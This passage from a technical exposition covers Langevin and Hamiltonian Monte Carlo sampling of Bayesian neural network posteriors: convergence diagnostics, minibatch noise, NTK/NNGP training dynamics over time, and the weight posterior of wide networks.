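min(1, exp(−(E(θ′) − E(θ))/T) × q(θ | θ′)/q(θ′ | θ)),

where q(θ′ | θ) is proportional to exp(−‖θ′ − θ + η∇E(θ)‖²/(4Tη)), the density of proposing θ′ from θ. The second ratio allows for the fact that a move and its reverse are not equally likely proposals. After a rejection, the old weights count once more as a sample. The Gibbs distribution is now exactly stationary at any step size, and an overlarge step causes many rejections instead of a wrong variance.

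Hamiltonian Monte Carlo applies the same idea to whole trajectories. It draws a random momentum, follows the frictionless motion for many small steps, and accepts the end point with a probability that depends on the change in total energy. Izmailov and colleagues recommend a trajectory of length πs/2, where s is the prior standard deviation, because this would give independent samples if the posterior were equal to the prior. On CIFAR-10 they measured how the acceptance probability depends on the step size:

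| Step size | Average acceptance probability |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 72.2% |
| 0.00005 | 46.3% |
| 0.0001 | 22.2% |
| 0.0005 | 12.5% |

They also replaced the ReLU with a smooth activation, which raised the acceptance rate.

The correction needs the energy of the full dataset at every proposal, so many samplers omit it. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) describes one such sampler, which instead keeps the discretisation error small and starts its chains from trained networks. According to the paper, this approach biases the samples but makes sampling more stable.

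### What minibatches add

The sum of the gradients over a minibatch of b examples, multiplied by n/b, estimates the loss gradient. The estimate is right on average, but its error changes from batch to batch. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) writes the covariance of this error as G(θ), because the covariance depends on the current weights. With squared-error loss, the gradient for example i is (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ). The error in the gradient estimate is therefore large where the network fits badly and zero where it fits every example exactly. It acts only in directions that change the output at some training input.

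Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has no other noise. If the gradient error has variance s² in a direction of curvature h, the same calculation as before gives a variance of

(ηs²/2)/(h(1 − ηh/2)),

so ηs²/2 takes the place of the temperature. This quantity differs between directions, changes as the weights move, and disappears as η shrinks, so no single T describes the result. With its one training example, the running example is an extreme case. Every batch is the full dataset, the gradient has no error, and the weights come to rest at a single network.

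Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, the method Welling and Teh proposed, keeps the minibatch gradient and adds the noise √(2Tη) ξ. The variance becomes

(T + ηs²/2)/(h(1 − ηh/2)),

which approaches the correct T/h as η shrinks. The step has to be small enough that ηs²/2 is far below T, which is demanding for large datasets because s² grows as n²/b. Suppose that n = 1,000 and b = 100, and that the gradients of single examples have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then s² is about 100, and at T = 0.01 a step of only 0.0002 already doubles the effective temperature.

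The name "stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics" does not always refer to a sampler. Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, use it for a continuous model of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, in which the noise vanishes at a minimiser. They prove that the expected loss converges exponentially to its minimum, whereas a sampler at positive temperature should keep the expected loss above the minimum.

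The gradient error affects how fast the bias vanishes. Paulin and Whalley (2026) proved in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* that the Wasserstein distance between the sampler's stationary distribution and the target is at most of order η if the gradient error has a finite fourth moment, and of order √η if only its variance is finite. In one of their examples, the error is zero except for rare, very large spikes. The stationary variance doesn't depend on how rare the spikes are, so measuring the variance would not reveal the slower rate.

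Small batches can still reduce the total computation despite their bias. In *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026) compared the total computation needed to estimate a posterior average to within a typical error ε. Leaving out constant factors, full gradients need less computation only when the dataset has fewer than 1/ε examples and the batches are a small enough fraction of it. By their formulas, for ε = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, full gradients need about a hundred times as much computation as batches of 50. Both this analysis and Paulin and Whalley's assume an energy with a single minimum and positive curvature everywhere, which rules out the curved ridges and symmetric copies of a network's posterior.

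Minibatch noise also makes the probability flux circulate. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) measured this departure from equilibrium in a least-squares problem and in independent component analysis, and found that it shrank as the batch size increased. For real networks the remaining error can be considerable. Izmailov and colleagues found that stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics and separately trained networks, which involve no posterior sampling, gave predictive distributions about equally close to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

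### Detecting a step that is too large

A very large step makes the loss spike or the weights overflow, but detecting a moderately large one takes a test. The most direct test is to halve η and repeat the run. Because the error is nearly proportional to η, doubling the second result and subtracting the first also gives a better estimate. In the one-weight model this is 2 × 0.263 − 0.278 = 0.248, close to the exact 0.25. However, distinguishing 0.263 from 0.278 takes several thousand independent samples.

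Wenzel and colleagues introduced two checks based on temperature that need less computation. With momentum, the variance of each r should be T. With or without momentum, the average of θᵢ ∂E/∂θᵢ should be T for every weight i. In the one-weight model, with θ measured from the minimum, this average is hv = 0.556 at η = 0.1 instead of 0.5, so the check detects the error. A chain that explores only one isolated peak of the posterior still passes this check, because the average is also T within a single peak.

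Statistics that compare parts of a run with each other cannot detect this error. At η = 1/h, the factor 1 − ηh is zero and successive samples are independent. Every measure of convergence is then perfect, even though the variance is twice what it should be.

One can check the sampler against a case with an exact solution. With fixed input weights, the posterior is Gaussian at any width, and the regression formulas give its mean and variance with the empirical kernel K̂ in place of K. Comparing the sampler's output with these values tests the noise, the decay and the step size, but not the movement of the input weights. When all the weights move, one can compare the output with the infinite-width values, which are 0.554 and 0.663 for the running example at T = 0.1, or with exact rejection samples on a small problem. A variance estimated from S independent samples has a relative error of about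 √(2/S), so confirming it to within 1% takes about 20,000 samples.

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a larger test from deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. It compares a sampler's estimate of the local learning coefficient with the known value. This coefficient describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed loss falls, and the sampler estimates it by dividing the average rise in loss above the minimum by T. At the step sizes where stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics was accurate on average, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. A version with adaptive steps like those of RMSprop was accurate over a wider range of step sizes. In a small language model, where the true value is unknown, too large a step made the adaptive version fail visibly, whereas the plain version could return plausible but wrong estimates. The benchmark covers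 only the neighbourhood of one solution.

### Detecting a run that is too short

The autocorrelation ρₖ is the correlation between values of a quantity k steps apart. The autocorrelation time is τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), and S successive samples are equivalent to S/τ independent ones, a number called the effective sample size. In the one-weight model at η = 0.1, ρₖ = 0.8ᵏ and τ = 9, so 9,000 steps are equivalent to 1,000 independent samples. Lowering η to 0.01 reduces the error in the variance from 11% to 1% but raises τ to 99.

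Each quantity has its own autocorrelation time τ. In the running example with fixed input weights, N = 1,000, T = 0.01 and η = 0.001, τ is about 3 steps for the output at the training input and about 400 for the output at the test input. A run of 4,000 steps gives more than a thousand effective samples of the training output but only about ten of the test output. A steady training loss is therefore poor evidence that the predictions have settled.

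Error bars have to allow for the correlation between saved networks. *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks* (2024) cuts the run into blocks and estimates the error from the spread of the block averages, lengthening the blocks until the estimate stops changing. According to the paper, thinning loses no precision if the interval between saved networks is shorter than the autocorrelation time.

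The burn-in needs a similar check. Izmailov and colleagues discarded more and more of the early samples and measured how well the rest performed. The length of the burn-in made no visible difference on the film reviews. On CIFAR-10, performance rose slowly until they had discarded about 50 samples per chain, so they used that number for both datasets.

All these estimates come from the run itself, so they cannot show correlations that last longer than the run. A quantity that takes a million steps to change looks constant over ten thousand, and the blocks will seem to agree.

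### Detecting a chain stuck in one region

Several chains with different starting points can reveal what a single chain hides. The usual statistic is R-hat, which for long chains is

R-hat = √(1 + V_between/V_within),

where V_between is the variance of the chains' means and V_within is the average variance inside a chain. It approaches 1 when the chains agree. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019) cites two recommended thresholds, an older one of 1.1 and a stricter one of 1.01 with at least four chains. The older threshold is very lenient: even chains with only about five effective samples each typically reach 1.1, while 1.01 takes about 50.

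R-hat should be calculated separately for outputs and weights, and the output values matter more to someone who only wants predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found R-hat below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews, but it was very large for some weights. Because hidden units are interchangeable, chains can give similar predictions even when their individual weights differ. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern, and adjustments that improved the weight diagnostics barely changed the predictions.

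Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Connecting the Dots* that even the outputs of different chains need not agree, because visiting different peaks is useful. They split each chain into four parts and calculate R-hat between the parts. This shows whether a chain has settled locally, but a permanently stuck chain also passes. If the outputs of long chains differ, each chain has covered only part of the posterior, and pooling the chains equally gives each part a weight that depends on the starting points instead of its posterior probability. The pooled predictions may be good, as they were in these experiments, without being correct posterior averages.

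Chains can also agree by accident. If a posterior has two separate, equally probable peaks and four chains each land in one at random, all four land in the same one with probability 1/8. If one peak has only 5% of the probability, all four miss it 81% of the time. Starting every chain from the same trained network makes such misses more likely.

Some chains get stuck immediately. Sommer and colleagues often saw this with ReLU networks, whose samplers never left the area around their random starting points. Starting each chain from a separately trained network solved the problem and cut the burn-in from 10,000 steps to 100. Chandra, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *Langevin-gradient parallel tempering for Bayesian neural learning*, instead ran copies of the network at several temperatures and let copies at neighbouring temperatures swap weights, with an accept-or-reject test for each swap.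 The hot copies move between regions more easily, and the swaps pass the weights they find down to the copy at the intended temperature.

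## How long training must run: fast fitting, then slow diffusion

Theory can predict how long noisy training must run for a very wide network and a fixed dataset. When the noise is weak, the network first fits the labels in a time that hardly depends on the temperature T, then needs a time of order 1/T before its predictions match the posterior.

The speed of training depends on the parameterisation, so the running example here uses the NTK version, f(x) = √(2/N) Σⱼ bⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), in which γ = T for every weight.

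### Fitting under the neural tangent kernel

Without noise or decay, each weight moves down the slope of the loss, and the chain rule turns this into an equation for the outputs:

df(x′)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x′, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

The gradients are with respect to all the weights, and Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a correction at one input moves the output at another. In a wide network, Θ hardly depends on the random initialization. It also hardly changes during fitting, because each weight needs to move only by about 1/√N to fit the labels. Wide networks therefore train like models that are linear in their weights, as *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) shows. Huang and Deng point out that a fixed kernel rules out feature learning.

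In the running example, both layers contribute to the kernel:

1. The output weights contribute the NNGP kernel, which is 1 for the training input with itself and 0.609 for the training and test inputs together.
2. The input weights contribute 2x·x′ times the probability that a unit is active at both inputs. This probability is ½ for the training input with itself, which gives 1, and ⅓ for the two inputs, which gives 0.333.
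3. The totals are Θ(x, x) = 2 and Θ(x, x′) = 0.942.

The error at the training input shrinks as exp(−2t), and each unit of correction there moves the output at the test input x′ by 0.942/2 = 0.471. Averaged over random initializations, the network's output starts at 0, so its mean prediction at x′ ends at 0.471. The NNGP posterior without label noise has a mean of 0.609 at x′.

A single network's final output also depends on its initialization. If the network has initial outputs f₀, its output at x′ ends at f₀(x′) + 0.471(1 − f₀(x)). Over many random initializations, this has variance 0.648, close to the posterior's 0.629, but its correlation with the untrained output f₀(x′) is 0.89. Continuing one such run at T = 0 gives no second sample, because the weights have stopped changing.

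With several training inputs, each eigenvector of the NTK matrix is a pattern of labels, and the network fits that pattern at a rate equal to the eigenvector's eigenvalue. Two nearly identical inputs produce a very small eigenvalue, so the network is slow to fit different labels to them. Fitting and diffusion happen on clearly separate timescales only if the smallest eigenvalue is far above γ.

The mean of 0.471 also depends on the parameterisation. In the standard version with N = 1,000 and one learning rate for all layers, the output weights do nearly all the fitting, and the noiseless prediction is 0.608. Drawing a network from the prior and then fitting only its output weights gives an exact noiseless posterior sample for a model with those hidden units. Short independent runs in the standard version can therefore predict almost correctly at large width if they start from the prior.

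### Diffusion among good solutions

In *Connecting NTK and NNGP* (2023), published in a journal as *Unified theoretical framework for wide neural network learning dynamics* (2025), Avidan, Li and Sompolinsky follow wide networks from random initialization to equilibrium. They put the width factors into the network, as in the running example, and give all initial weights variance s₀² and all prior weights variance s². They set the weight decay to γ = T/s², so lowering T does not change the prior.

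At first the loss gradient is of order one, while the decay and the noise variance are of order T, so the weights stay close to the noiseless path. Once the loss has fallen to order T, its gradient is no stronger than the decay. The weights then diffuse among values that fit the labels, and lose their dependence on the initial weights over a time of 1/γ = s²/T. If γ stayed fixed as T fell, this time would not grow, and the distribution of the weights would approach a cold posterior instead.

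One of their simulations shows both phases. They trained 100 networks of width 10,000 to tell aeroplanes from frogs, using 400 images, T = 0.0001, s₀ = 0.2 and s = 1. The training loss fell quickly and stayed low. Meanwhile the standard deviation of the weights slowly grew from 0.2 towards 1, and the test loss fluctuated widely. The runs took 300,000 steps of size 0.1, for a total training time of 30,000, or three times 1/γ.

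For the running example with T = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, fitting the label to within 0.01 takes about 23 steps. On average, a weight still has 37% of its initial value after a time of 1/γ, which is 1,000 steps, and 5% after 3,000 steps.

### The time-dependent kernel

The theory replaces the fixed tangent kernel with one that compares gradients at two times, which Avidan and colleagues call the neural dynamical kernel:

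K_d(t, t′; x, x′) = exp(−γ|t − t′|) E₀[∇f_t(x)·∇f_t′(x′)].

E₀ is an average over networks whose weights move under decay and noise alone, without any labels. The covariance of such a weight at times t and t′ is

s² exp(−γ|t − t′|) + (s₀² − s²) exp(−γ(t + t′)).

If m(x, t) is the average output at time t over random starts and noise, then

m(x, t) = ∫₀ᵗ Σᵢ K_d(t, t′; x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − m(xᵢ, t′)) dt′.

An error at time t′ pushes the weights in a direction that reduces the error. By time t, decay has shrunk that push, and noise has turned the gradient so that the same change in the weights has less effect on the output. The kernel K_d includes both effects. Ringel and colleagues use field theory to derive a similar equation. In their equation, the rate of change of the output is an NTK term plus an integral over past errors, and the integral goes to zero as the noise does.

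At times far below 1/γ, K_d is still equal to the NTK, and the equation gives the exponential fit described above. At long times, suppose that s = s₀ = 1 and let C(τ) be the covariance between the outputs of a drifting random network at two inputs, a time τ apart. Avidan and colleagues prove the following relation, a case of what physicists call the fluctuation–dissipation theorem:

K_d(τ) = −(1/T) dC/dτ.

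The total area under the kernel is therefore C(0)/T, which is the NNGP kernel divided by T. In the running example, a constant error e at the training input produces an output of e/T there and 0.609e/T at the test input. The output and the error add up to the label, so e/T + e = 1 and e = T/(1 + T). The test prediction is 0.609/(1 + T), which is exactly the regression formula for the infinitely wide network.

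Between the two ends, the integral equation has no simple solution for the ReLU. Solving it numerically for the running example, with small T and s = s₀ = 1, gives:

| Time | After fitting | 0.5/T | 1/T | 2/T | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction at x′ | 0.471 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.609 |

The derivation takes the width to infinity with the dataset fixed, and uses the replica method of statistical physics, which is not rigorous. In simulations trained on ten images of the digits 0 and 1, with T = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, the average of 5,000 networks of width 1,000 agreed closely with the predicted curve at a test image. Avidan and colleagues also found close agreement on two artificial training points at T = 0.001, in runs of a million steps, or ten times 1/γ.

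### Initial weights and stopping early

The initial variance mainly controls how fast the network fits the data, and the prior variance controls how fast it diffuses toward the posterior. In the running example, the fitting rate is 2s₀² and the diffusion time is s²/T, so raising both variances speeds up fitting and slows diffusion.

A small initial variance also makes the early error bars far too narrow. With s₀ = 0.2 in the running example, all the networks start close to zero, so the standard deviation at x′ is only 0.03 after fitting, compared with 0.79 at equilibrium. The smaller variance leaves the mean after fitting at 0.471, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network only rescales its kernel.

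For a sigmoidal activation such as the error function, the variances also affect the mean. Small weights keep the hidden units in the nearly linear part of the activation, and large weights make them behave like steps. Avidan and colleagues solved their equations for 1,000 images of aeroplanes and frogs. With small s₀ and large s, accuracy was 10% better at equilibrium than after fitting. With large s₀ and small s, it was 12% better after fitting than at equilibrium.

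When s₀²/s² was small, the mean prediction often overshot its equilibrium value, and in some examples the test error was lowest partway through the diffusion. In an artificial problem with orthogonal training inputs, this happened in networks with up to three hidden layers but not in deeper ones. Stopping at such a point differs from ordinary early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted the noise in the labels, because here the network has already fitted it. It may be good for prediction, but the networks are not posterior samples, so a good test score is weak evidence that the sampler has converged.

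These results concern "lazy" networks, in which the labels do not change the hidden-layer kernel at infinite width. In the 2025 workshop paper *Langevin Learning Dynamics in Lazy and Non-Lazy Wide Neural Networks*, Avidan and Sompolinsky extended the analysis to non-lazy networks, whose kernel does adapt. They found non-lazy networks more resilient to noise and to small initial weights than lazy ones. The networks were linear, so it is unclear how far the comparison carries over to ReLU networks.

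### Why outputs can settle before the weights

The weights keep drifting at equilibrium, but the output at the training input hardly changes because the loss gradient corrects it quickly. In the running example, this correction has a rate of 2, while the weights lose their dependence on their starting values at a rate of only T. Avidan and colleagues tested how much depends on the correction by freezing the output weights and letting the input weights drift without labels. In the running example, the mean output at x would then fall from 1 to 0.52 after a time 1/T and to 0.32 in the long run, and the prediction at x′ would also fall to 0.32. The remaining output reflects only the average activity of the units, which for the ReLU depends only on the length of the input. In their calculation for handwritten digits, this was enough to separate 0 from 1 with 90% accuracy, but 4 and 9 became indistinguishable.

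Test outputs can also settle early, because they depend on averages over many units. In the standard parameterisation with N = 1,000 and T = 0.01, the output weights become nearly independent of their initial values in a time of about 0.2, and the input weights in about 100. If the input weights are initialised from the prior, their empirical kernel is already close to the infinite-width one and stays close as they change. The predictions can therefore reach equilibrium about 500 times sooner than the input weights. This saves little computation compared with the other parameterisation, because the largest stable step is about 250 times smaller.

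### Langevin dynamics on functions

Could we skip the weights and write a noisy training equation for the outputs themselves? For a model that is linear in its weights, such as the running example with fixed input weights, we can. Let f be the vector of outputs at any finite set of inputs that includes the training inputs, and let Θ be the tangent kernel matrix at these inputs, which is now constant. We assume that it is invertible. Multiplying the weight equation by the gradients of the outputs gives

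df = −Θ(∇L(f) + γΘ⁻¹f) dt + √(2TΘ) dB,

where √(2TΘ) is a matrix square root. The prior kernel is K = (T/γ)Θ, so the bracket is the gradient of the function-space energy

L(f) + (T/2) fᵀK⁻¹f.

This is the preconditioned training equation with D = Θ. Its stationary density is proportional to exp(−L(f)/T − ½fᵀK⁻¹f), which is the Gaussian-process posterior. The weight-space and function-space descriptions agree at all times during training, not only at equilibrium. The NTK and the prior kernel are proportional here, so the noiseless prediction also equals the low-temperature posterior mean.

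Infinitely wide linear networks are nearly as simple. With h layers of weights and s = s₀ = 1, their time-dependent kernel is a single exponential with rate hγ, and differentiating the integral equation removes the integral:

dm/dt = hK(y − m) − hγm,

where m is the vector of mean outputs at the training inputs and K is the prior kernel matrix there. Avidan and colleagues note that in such networks the mean prediction stays at its NTK value during the diffusion, apart from corrections of order T. The predictions of single networks still change. At low T, their correlation with the outputs at an earlier time falls as exp(−hγτ), faster than the exp(−γτ) of a single weight.

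The ReLU breaks this equivalence even at infinite width. For a random network drifting without labels, the covariance of the output at x with its later value is

0.318 exp(−γτ) + 0.5 exp(−2γτ) + 0.159 exp(−3γτ) + smaller terms.

A Langevin equation for this output alone would give a single exponential, since the process is Gaussian. The output at one moment is therefore not enough to predict its future distribution, so the general theory needs an integral over the past.

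### A guarantee for finite networks

In 2026, Tsipory and colleagues proved that the expected training loss of a finite network falls exponentially to a floor under noisy gradient flow. The theorem covers networks of any fixed depth with hidden layers of equal width, under these assumptions:

- The activation is bounded and smooth, has bounded first and second derivatives, and is zero at zero. This covers tanh but not the ReLU.
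- All inputs have the same suitably scaled length, and the labels are bounded.
- The first hidden layer separates the inputs, in the sense that the smallest eigenvalue λ₁ of its infinite-width kernel matrix is positive.
- The weights start from the prior, and the weight decay matches it.

With their averaged loss, the label-noise variance is σ² = n/β, where β is the inverse temperature. In the standard parameterisation, the bound on the average loss is

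E[loss at t] ≤ (E[initial loss] − floor) exp(−cλ₁Nt/n) + floor,

where c is a constant. The exponent contains the width and the number of examples, but not the temperature.

The proof has to control the network at times when the weights may be far from their start. Earlier proofs usually kept the weights close to it, which noise makes difficult. Tsipory and colleagues instead compare probabilities at time t with probabilities at the start. For any event A and any α > 1,

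P_t(A) ≤ (E₀[exp(2(α − 1)βL̄)])^(1/(2α)) × P₀(A)^((α−1)/α),

where L̄ is the average loss over the examples and E₀ averages over the random start. The inequality extends the second-law argument of Harel and colleagues from the Kullback–Leibler divergence to a wider family of divergences. An event that is rare enough at the start stays rare throughout training.

The rest of the proof proceeds as follows.

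1. Itô's formula, the chain rule for Brownian motion, splits the rate of change of the expected loss into a descent term and terms from noise and decay.
2. The descent is at least proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix times the loss.
3. At the random start, this eigenvalue is at least of order Nλ₁, except with a probability that is exponentially small in N/n, up to logarithms.
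4. The inequality carries this bound over to every later time and also limits the other terms.
5. The expected loss then obeys an inequality of the form dE[L̄]/dt ≤ −rE[L̄] + a, which gives exponential decay to the floor a/r.

The fourth step is why the theorem requires such wide networks. To keep the first factor in the inequality of order one, α − 1 must be of order 1/β, so the small starting probability is raised to a power of only about 1/β. The width must therefore exceed βn = n²/σ², ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on λ₁. With 1,000 examples and a label-noise variance of 0.01, this is about 100 million units per layer. A higher temperature lowers the required width but raises the floor. The theorem also requires σ² to be at most of order λ₁.

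For one hidden layer in the standard parameterisation, the floor is of order σ², and a fixed target loss requires a width of order n². For deeper networks, the guaranteed floor is of order nσ², and the required width is of order n³. Comparable results for noiseless training need widths of order n^(5/3) and n². A floor of order σ² is expected because noise keeps the outputs moving. At T = 0.1, the running example has an average training loss of 0.05 at equilibrium. If the noise stops at a suitable time, the loss of a network with one hidden layer can then fall to zero. Tsipory and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability under some further conditions.

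They also trained small networks at label-noise variances of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.01. The loss levelled off at values proportional to the temperature. The gradients of the outputs turned substantially away from their initial directions, so the networks had left the lazy regime. This is consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it.

The theorem bounds the training loss and does not show that the weights or the predictions have reached the posterior. In the two-phase theory, the loss is already at its floor when the mean prediction of the running example is still near 0.471. The loss can therefore fall at a fast rate that does not depend on T while the network approaches the posterior slowly, over a time of order 1/T.

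### Proving that the chain has reached the posterior

Proofs of convergence to the whole Gibbs distribution usually rely on a log-Sobolev inequality. Let p_∞ be the Gibbs distribution. The inequality holds with constant ρ if every distribution p satisfies

KL(p‖p_∞) ≤ (1/(2ρ)) E_p‖∇ ln(p/p_∞)‖².

Under noisy gradient flow, the divergence KL(p_t‖p_∞) falls at a rate of T times the expectation on the right, with p = p_t. The inequality therefore gives

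KL(p_t‖p_∞) ≤ exp(−2ρTt) KL(p₀‖p_∞).

For the Gaussian prior alone, ρ = γ/T, and the divergence falls as exp(−2γt), which matches the diffusion time of the two-phase theory. If an energy barrier separates two regions, ρ is much smaller, because crossing a barrier of height H takes a time of order exp(H/T). Tsipory and colleagues avoid relying on ρ because it typically shrinks exponentially as T falls.

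A linear network with one hidden unit and output b(w·x) shows how large the effect can be. With label 1 and T = 0.01, the posterior has two equal peaks that differ only in the signs of all the weights. To move between them, the network's output at the training input must pass through zero, where the loss is ½. The barrier is about 0.49, so crossing it takes time of order exp(49), or about 10²¹.

Yet the two peaks represent the same functions. A chain that never leaves one of them can still give correct predictions, and a log-Sobolev bound for the weights is then far too pessimistic. In a wide network, this barrier disappears because each unit contributes so little to the output that it can change sign while the others compensate. Log-Sobolev bounds account for every barrier between sets of weights, even those that don't affect the predictions. The loss theorem ignores barriers altogether.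 For a finite nonlinear network at low temperature, several multiples of 1/γ is a reasonable first guess for the burn-in, to be tested with the checks on autocorrelation and separate chains.

### The order of the limits

"Train for a long time with very little noise" does not define a unique prediction. In the running example the result depends on how the training time compares with 1/T:

| Limits | Mean prediction at x′ |
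|---|---|
| T → 0 first, then t → ∞ | 0.471 |
| T → 0 with t = 1/T | 0.58 |
| t → ∞ first, then T → 0 | 0.609 |

The width is infinite in all three rows. Noiseless training corresponds to the top row, because the time 1/T is then infinite and diffusion never begins.

The order of the zero-temperature and infinite-width limits can also matter, even at equilibrium. In the earlier example with label 0 and a fixed prior, the output variance at x′ is 0.39 at any width if the temperature goes to zero first, and 0.63 if the width goes to infinity first.

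In the running example at fixed T, the limits of infinite time and infinite width can be taken in either order with the same result. Avidan and colleagues take the width to infinity first and get 0.609/(1 + T). If time goes to infinity first, each finite network reaches its own posterior, and the theorem of Hron and colleagues gives the same value as the width grows.

The order can matter again if barriers grow with the size of the model. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a non-lazy model with an attention layer, which sets how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. The task was to copy the previous symbol. With standard softmax attention, the posterior had two competing attention patterns, and the copying pattern abruptly became the more probable one near 300 training sequences. In their theory, the difference in log probability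 between patterns grows with the sequence length and with a scaling factor that strengthens feature learning. The time to cross from one pattern to the other should then grow exponentially with both, so a chain in a very large model could stay in the less probable pattern for as long as anyone could practically run it. Lavie and colleagues therefore calculate the most probable pattern "separately from whether an optimizer reaches it".

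## The distribution of the weights at large width, and faster sampling

Noisy training of a very wide network barely changes the distribution of any single weight. Hron and colleagues proved this in 2020, along with the convergence of the predictions. As the width grows, the joint posterior of any fixed list of weights, say the first thousand, converges to their prior. This is not very informative in the standard parameterisation, because the prior itself shrinks to zero as the width grows. This section therefore uses the NTK parameterisation, in which every weight has prior variance 1. The only exception to the theorem is a bias added to the output, whose posterior still depends on the data.

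The predictions still depend on the data. If all the weights were independent standard Gaussians, the network's mean output would be zero, but in the running example at T = 0.1 the posterior mean at the training input is 0.909. This nonzero mean is compatible with the theorem because the theorem covers only a fixed list of weights, which becomes a vanishing share of the total as the network grows. Hron and colleagues note that we can learn little about finite networks from the theorem.

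### Small shifts shared by many weights

If we hold the input weights of the running example fixed, its output at the training input is a linear function of the output weights bⱼ, with coefficients

ψⱼ = √(2/N) φ(wⱼ·x).

The squares of these coefficients add up to the empirical kernel K̂, which is close to 1 in a wide network. Bayesian linear regression then gives the posterior of the output weights:

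- The mean of bⱼ is ψⱼ/(K̂ + T).
- The variance of bⱼ is 1 − ψⱼ²/(K̂ + T).
- The covariance of bⱼ and bₖ is −ψⱼψₖ/(K̂ + T).

For N = 1,000, T = 0.1 and a unit with wⱼ·x = 1, the coefficient ψⱼ is 0.045. The mean of the unit's output weight therefore shifts by 0.041 standard deviations, and the weight's variance falls by 0.2%. Someone who looked only at this weight would need about 2,400 independent samples for the shift to reach two standard errors.

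In the output, however, the shifts all add in the same direction. The mean output is Σⱼ ψⱼ²/(K̂ + T) = 1/1.1 = 0.909, at any width. The variance of the output falls from 1 to 0.091. The narrowing of the individual weights accounts for only 0.005 of this drop, and the covariances between weights account for the rest. Each covariance is about −0.002 or smaller in size, but there are almost half a million pairs of weights.

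The same thing happens in a linear network for weights in different layers. Kobialka and colleagues consider N linear units, each with an input weight and an output weight, and require the products of the two weights to add up to a slope β. By symmetry every weight has mean zero, and its variance approaches the prior variance as N grows. The covariance between the two weights of each unit is β/N, which goes to zero as N grows, but the N covariances always add up to β.

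They also looked for this pattern in sampled nonlinear networks. For a network with four hidden layers trained on airfoil measurements, they drew ten million samples from 10,000 chains. Most weights between hidden layers had distributions close to the Gaussian prior, while weights in the first and last layers often had several peaks or were much more concentrated. The correlation matrix of the weights still had an intricate structure, so histograms of single weights that look like the prior are not evidence that a sampler has failed to fit the data.

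### The divergence from prior to posterior

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the change in all the weights together. For a Gibbs distribution, an identity from the proof of the overfitting bound gives

KL(prior‖posterior) = E₀[L]/T + ln Z,

where E₀[L] is the average loss of a random network and Z is the evidence. In a wide network the average loss is ½(Tr K + ‖y‖²), where Tr K is the sum of the diagonal entries of the kernel matrix. Inserting the Gaussian-process formula for Z, and writing σ² for T, gives the limit

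½ [ Tr K/σ² + ‖y‖²/σ² − yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ln det(I + K/σ²) ].

Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, derived this formula and showed that it equals the divergence between the Gaussian-process prior and posterior over functions. In the limit, the posterior over weights therefore diverges from its prior only as much as the posterior over functions diverges from its own.

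For one training input with kernel value 1, label 1 and σ² = 0.1, the divergence is

½ (10 + 10 − 0.909 − 2.398) = 8.35 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. This number does not shrink as the network grows. In the running example, it comes from a single direction in weight space. Let s = Σⱼ ψⱼbⱼ/√K̂ be the component of the output weights along the vector ψ. Under the prior, s has mean 0 and variance 1. Under the posterior, it has mean 0.909 and variance 0.091. The divergence between these two Gaussians is again 8.35. The direction of ψ is spread over about half of the units, which is why no single weight reveals it.

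The divergence is asymmetric. It is only 1.16 nats from posterior to prior, because functions that fit the label are reasonably probable under the prior, whereas most functions drawn from the prior are very improbable under the posterior.

### A change of variables that restores the prior

Since the data act on the output weights in a known way, we can undo their effect. Let W stand for all the weights below the output layer, and let Ψ be the matrix whose rows contain the coefficients ψⱼ for each training input. The outputs at the training inputs are then Ψb, and the empirical kernel matrix is K̂ = ΨΨᵀ. Given W, the output weights have a Gaussian posterior with

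covariance Σ = (I + ΨᵀΨ/σ²)⁻¹ and mean μ = ΣΨᵀy/σ².

Hron and colleagues replace b by the standardised variable

z = Σ^(−1/2)(b − μ)

and leave W unchanged. In the running example, this moves the component s back from 0.909 to zero, stretches its standard deviation from 0.30 to 1, and leaves the other N − 1 directions alone. Both μ and Σ depend on W, so the map changes whenever the hidden layers change.

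The transformed posterior approaches a standard Gaussian for the following reasons.

1. Given W, the variable z is exactly standard Gaussian at every width.
2. Integrating over the output weights leaves the posterior density of W, which is proportional to p(W) Z(K̂). Here p(W) is the prior and Z(K̂) is the Gaussian-process evidence with the empirical kernel in place of K.
3. The labels therefore affect W only through K̂. As the width grows, K̂ converges to the fixed matrix K, so Z(K̂) approaches a constant and p(W) Z(K̂) approaches a multiple of the prior.
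4. The divergence from the standard Gaussian to the transformed posterior is ln E[Z(K̂)] − E[ln Z(K̂)], with both averages over the prior. This difference is zero when Z(K̂) is constant, and it tends to zero as the width grows.

The theorem requires positive label noise, a Gaussian prior and likelihood, and a kernel K̂ that converges to K in probability and on average. These conditions hold for most common architectures, including convolutional and attention networks, if the output layer is linear.

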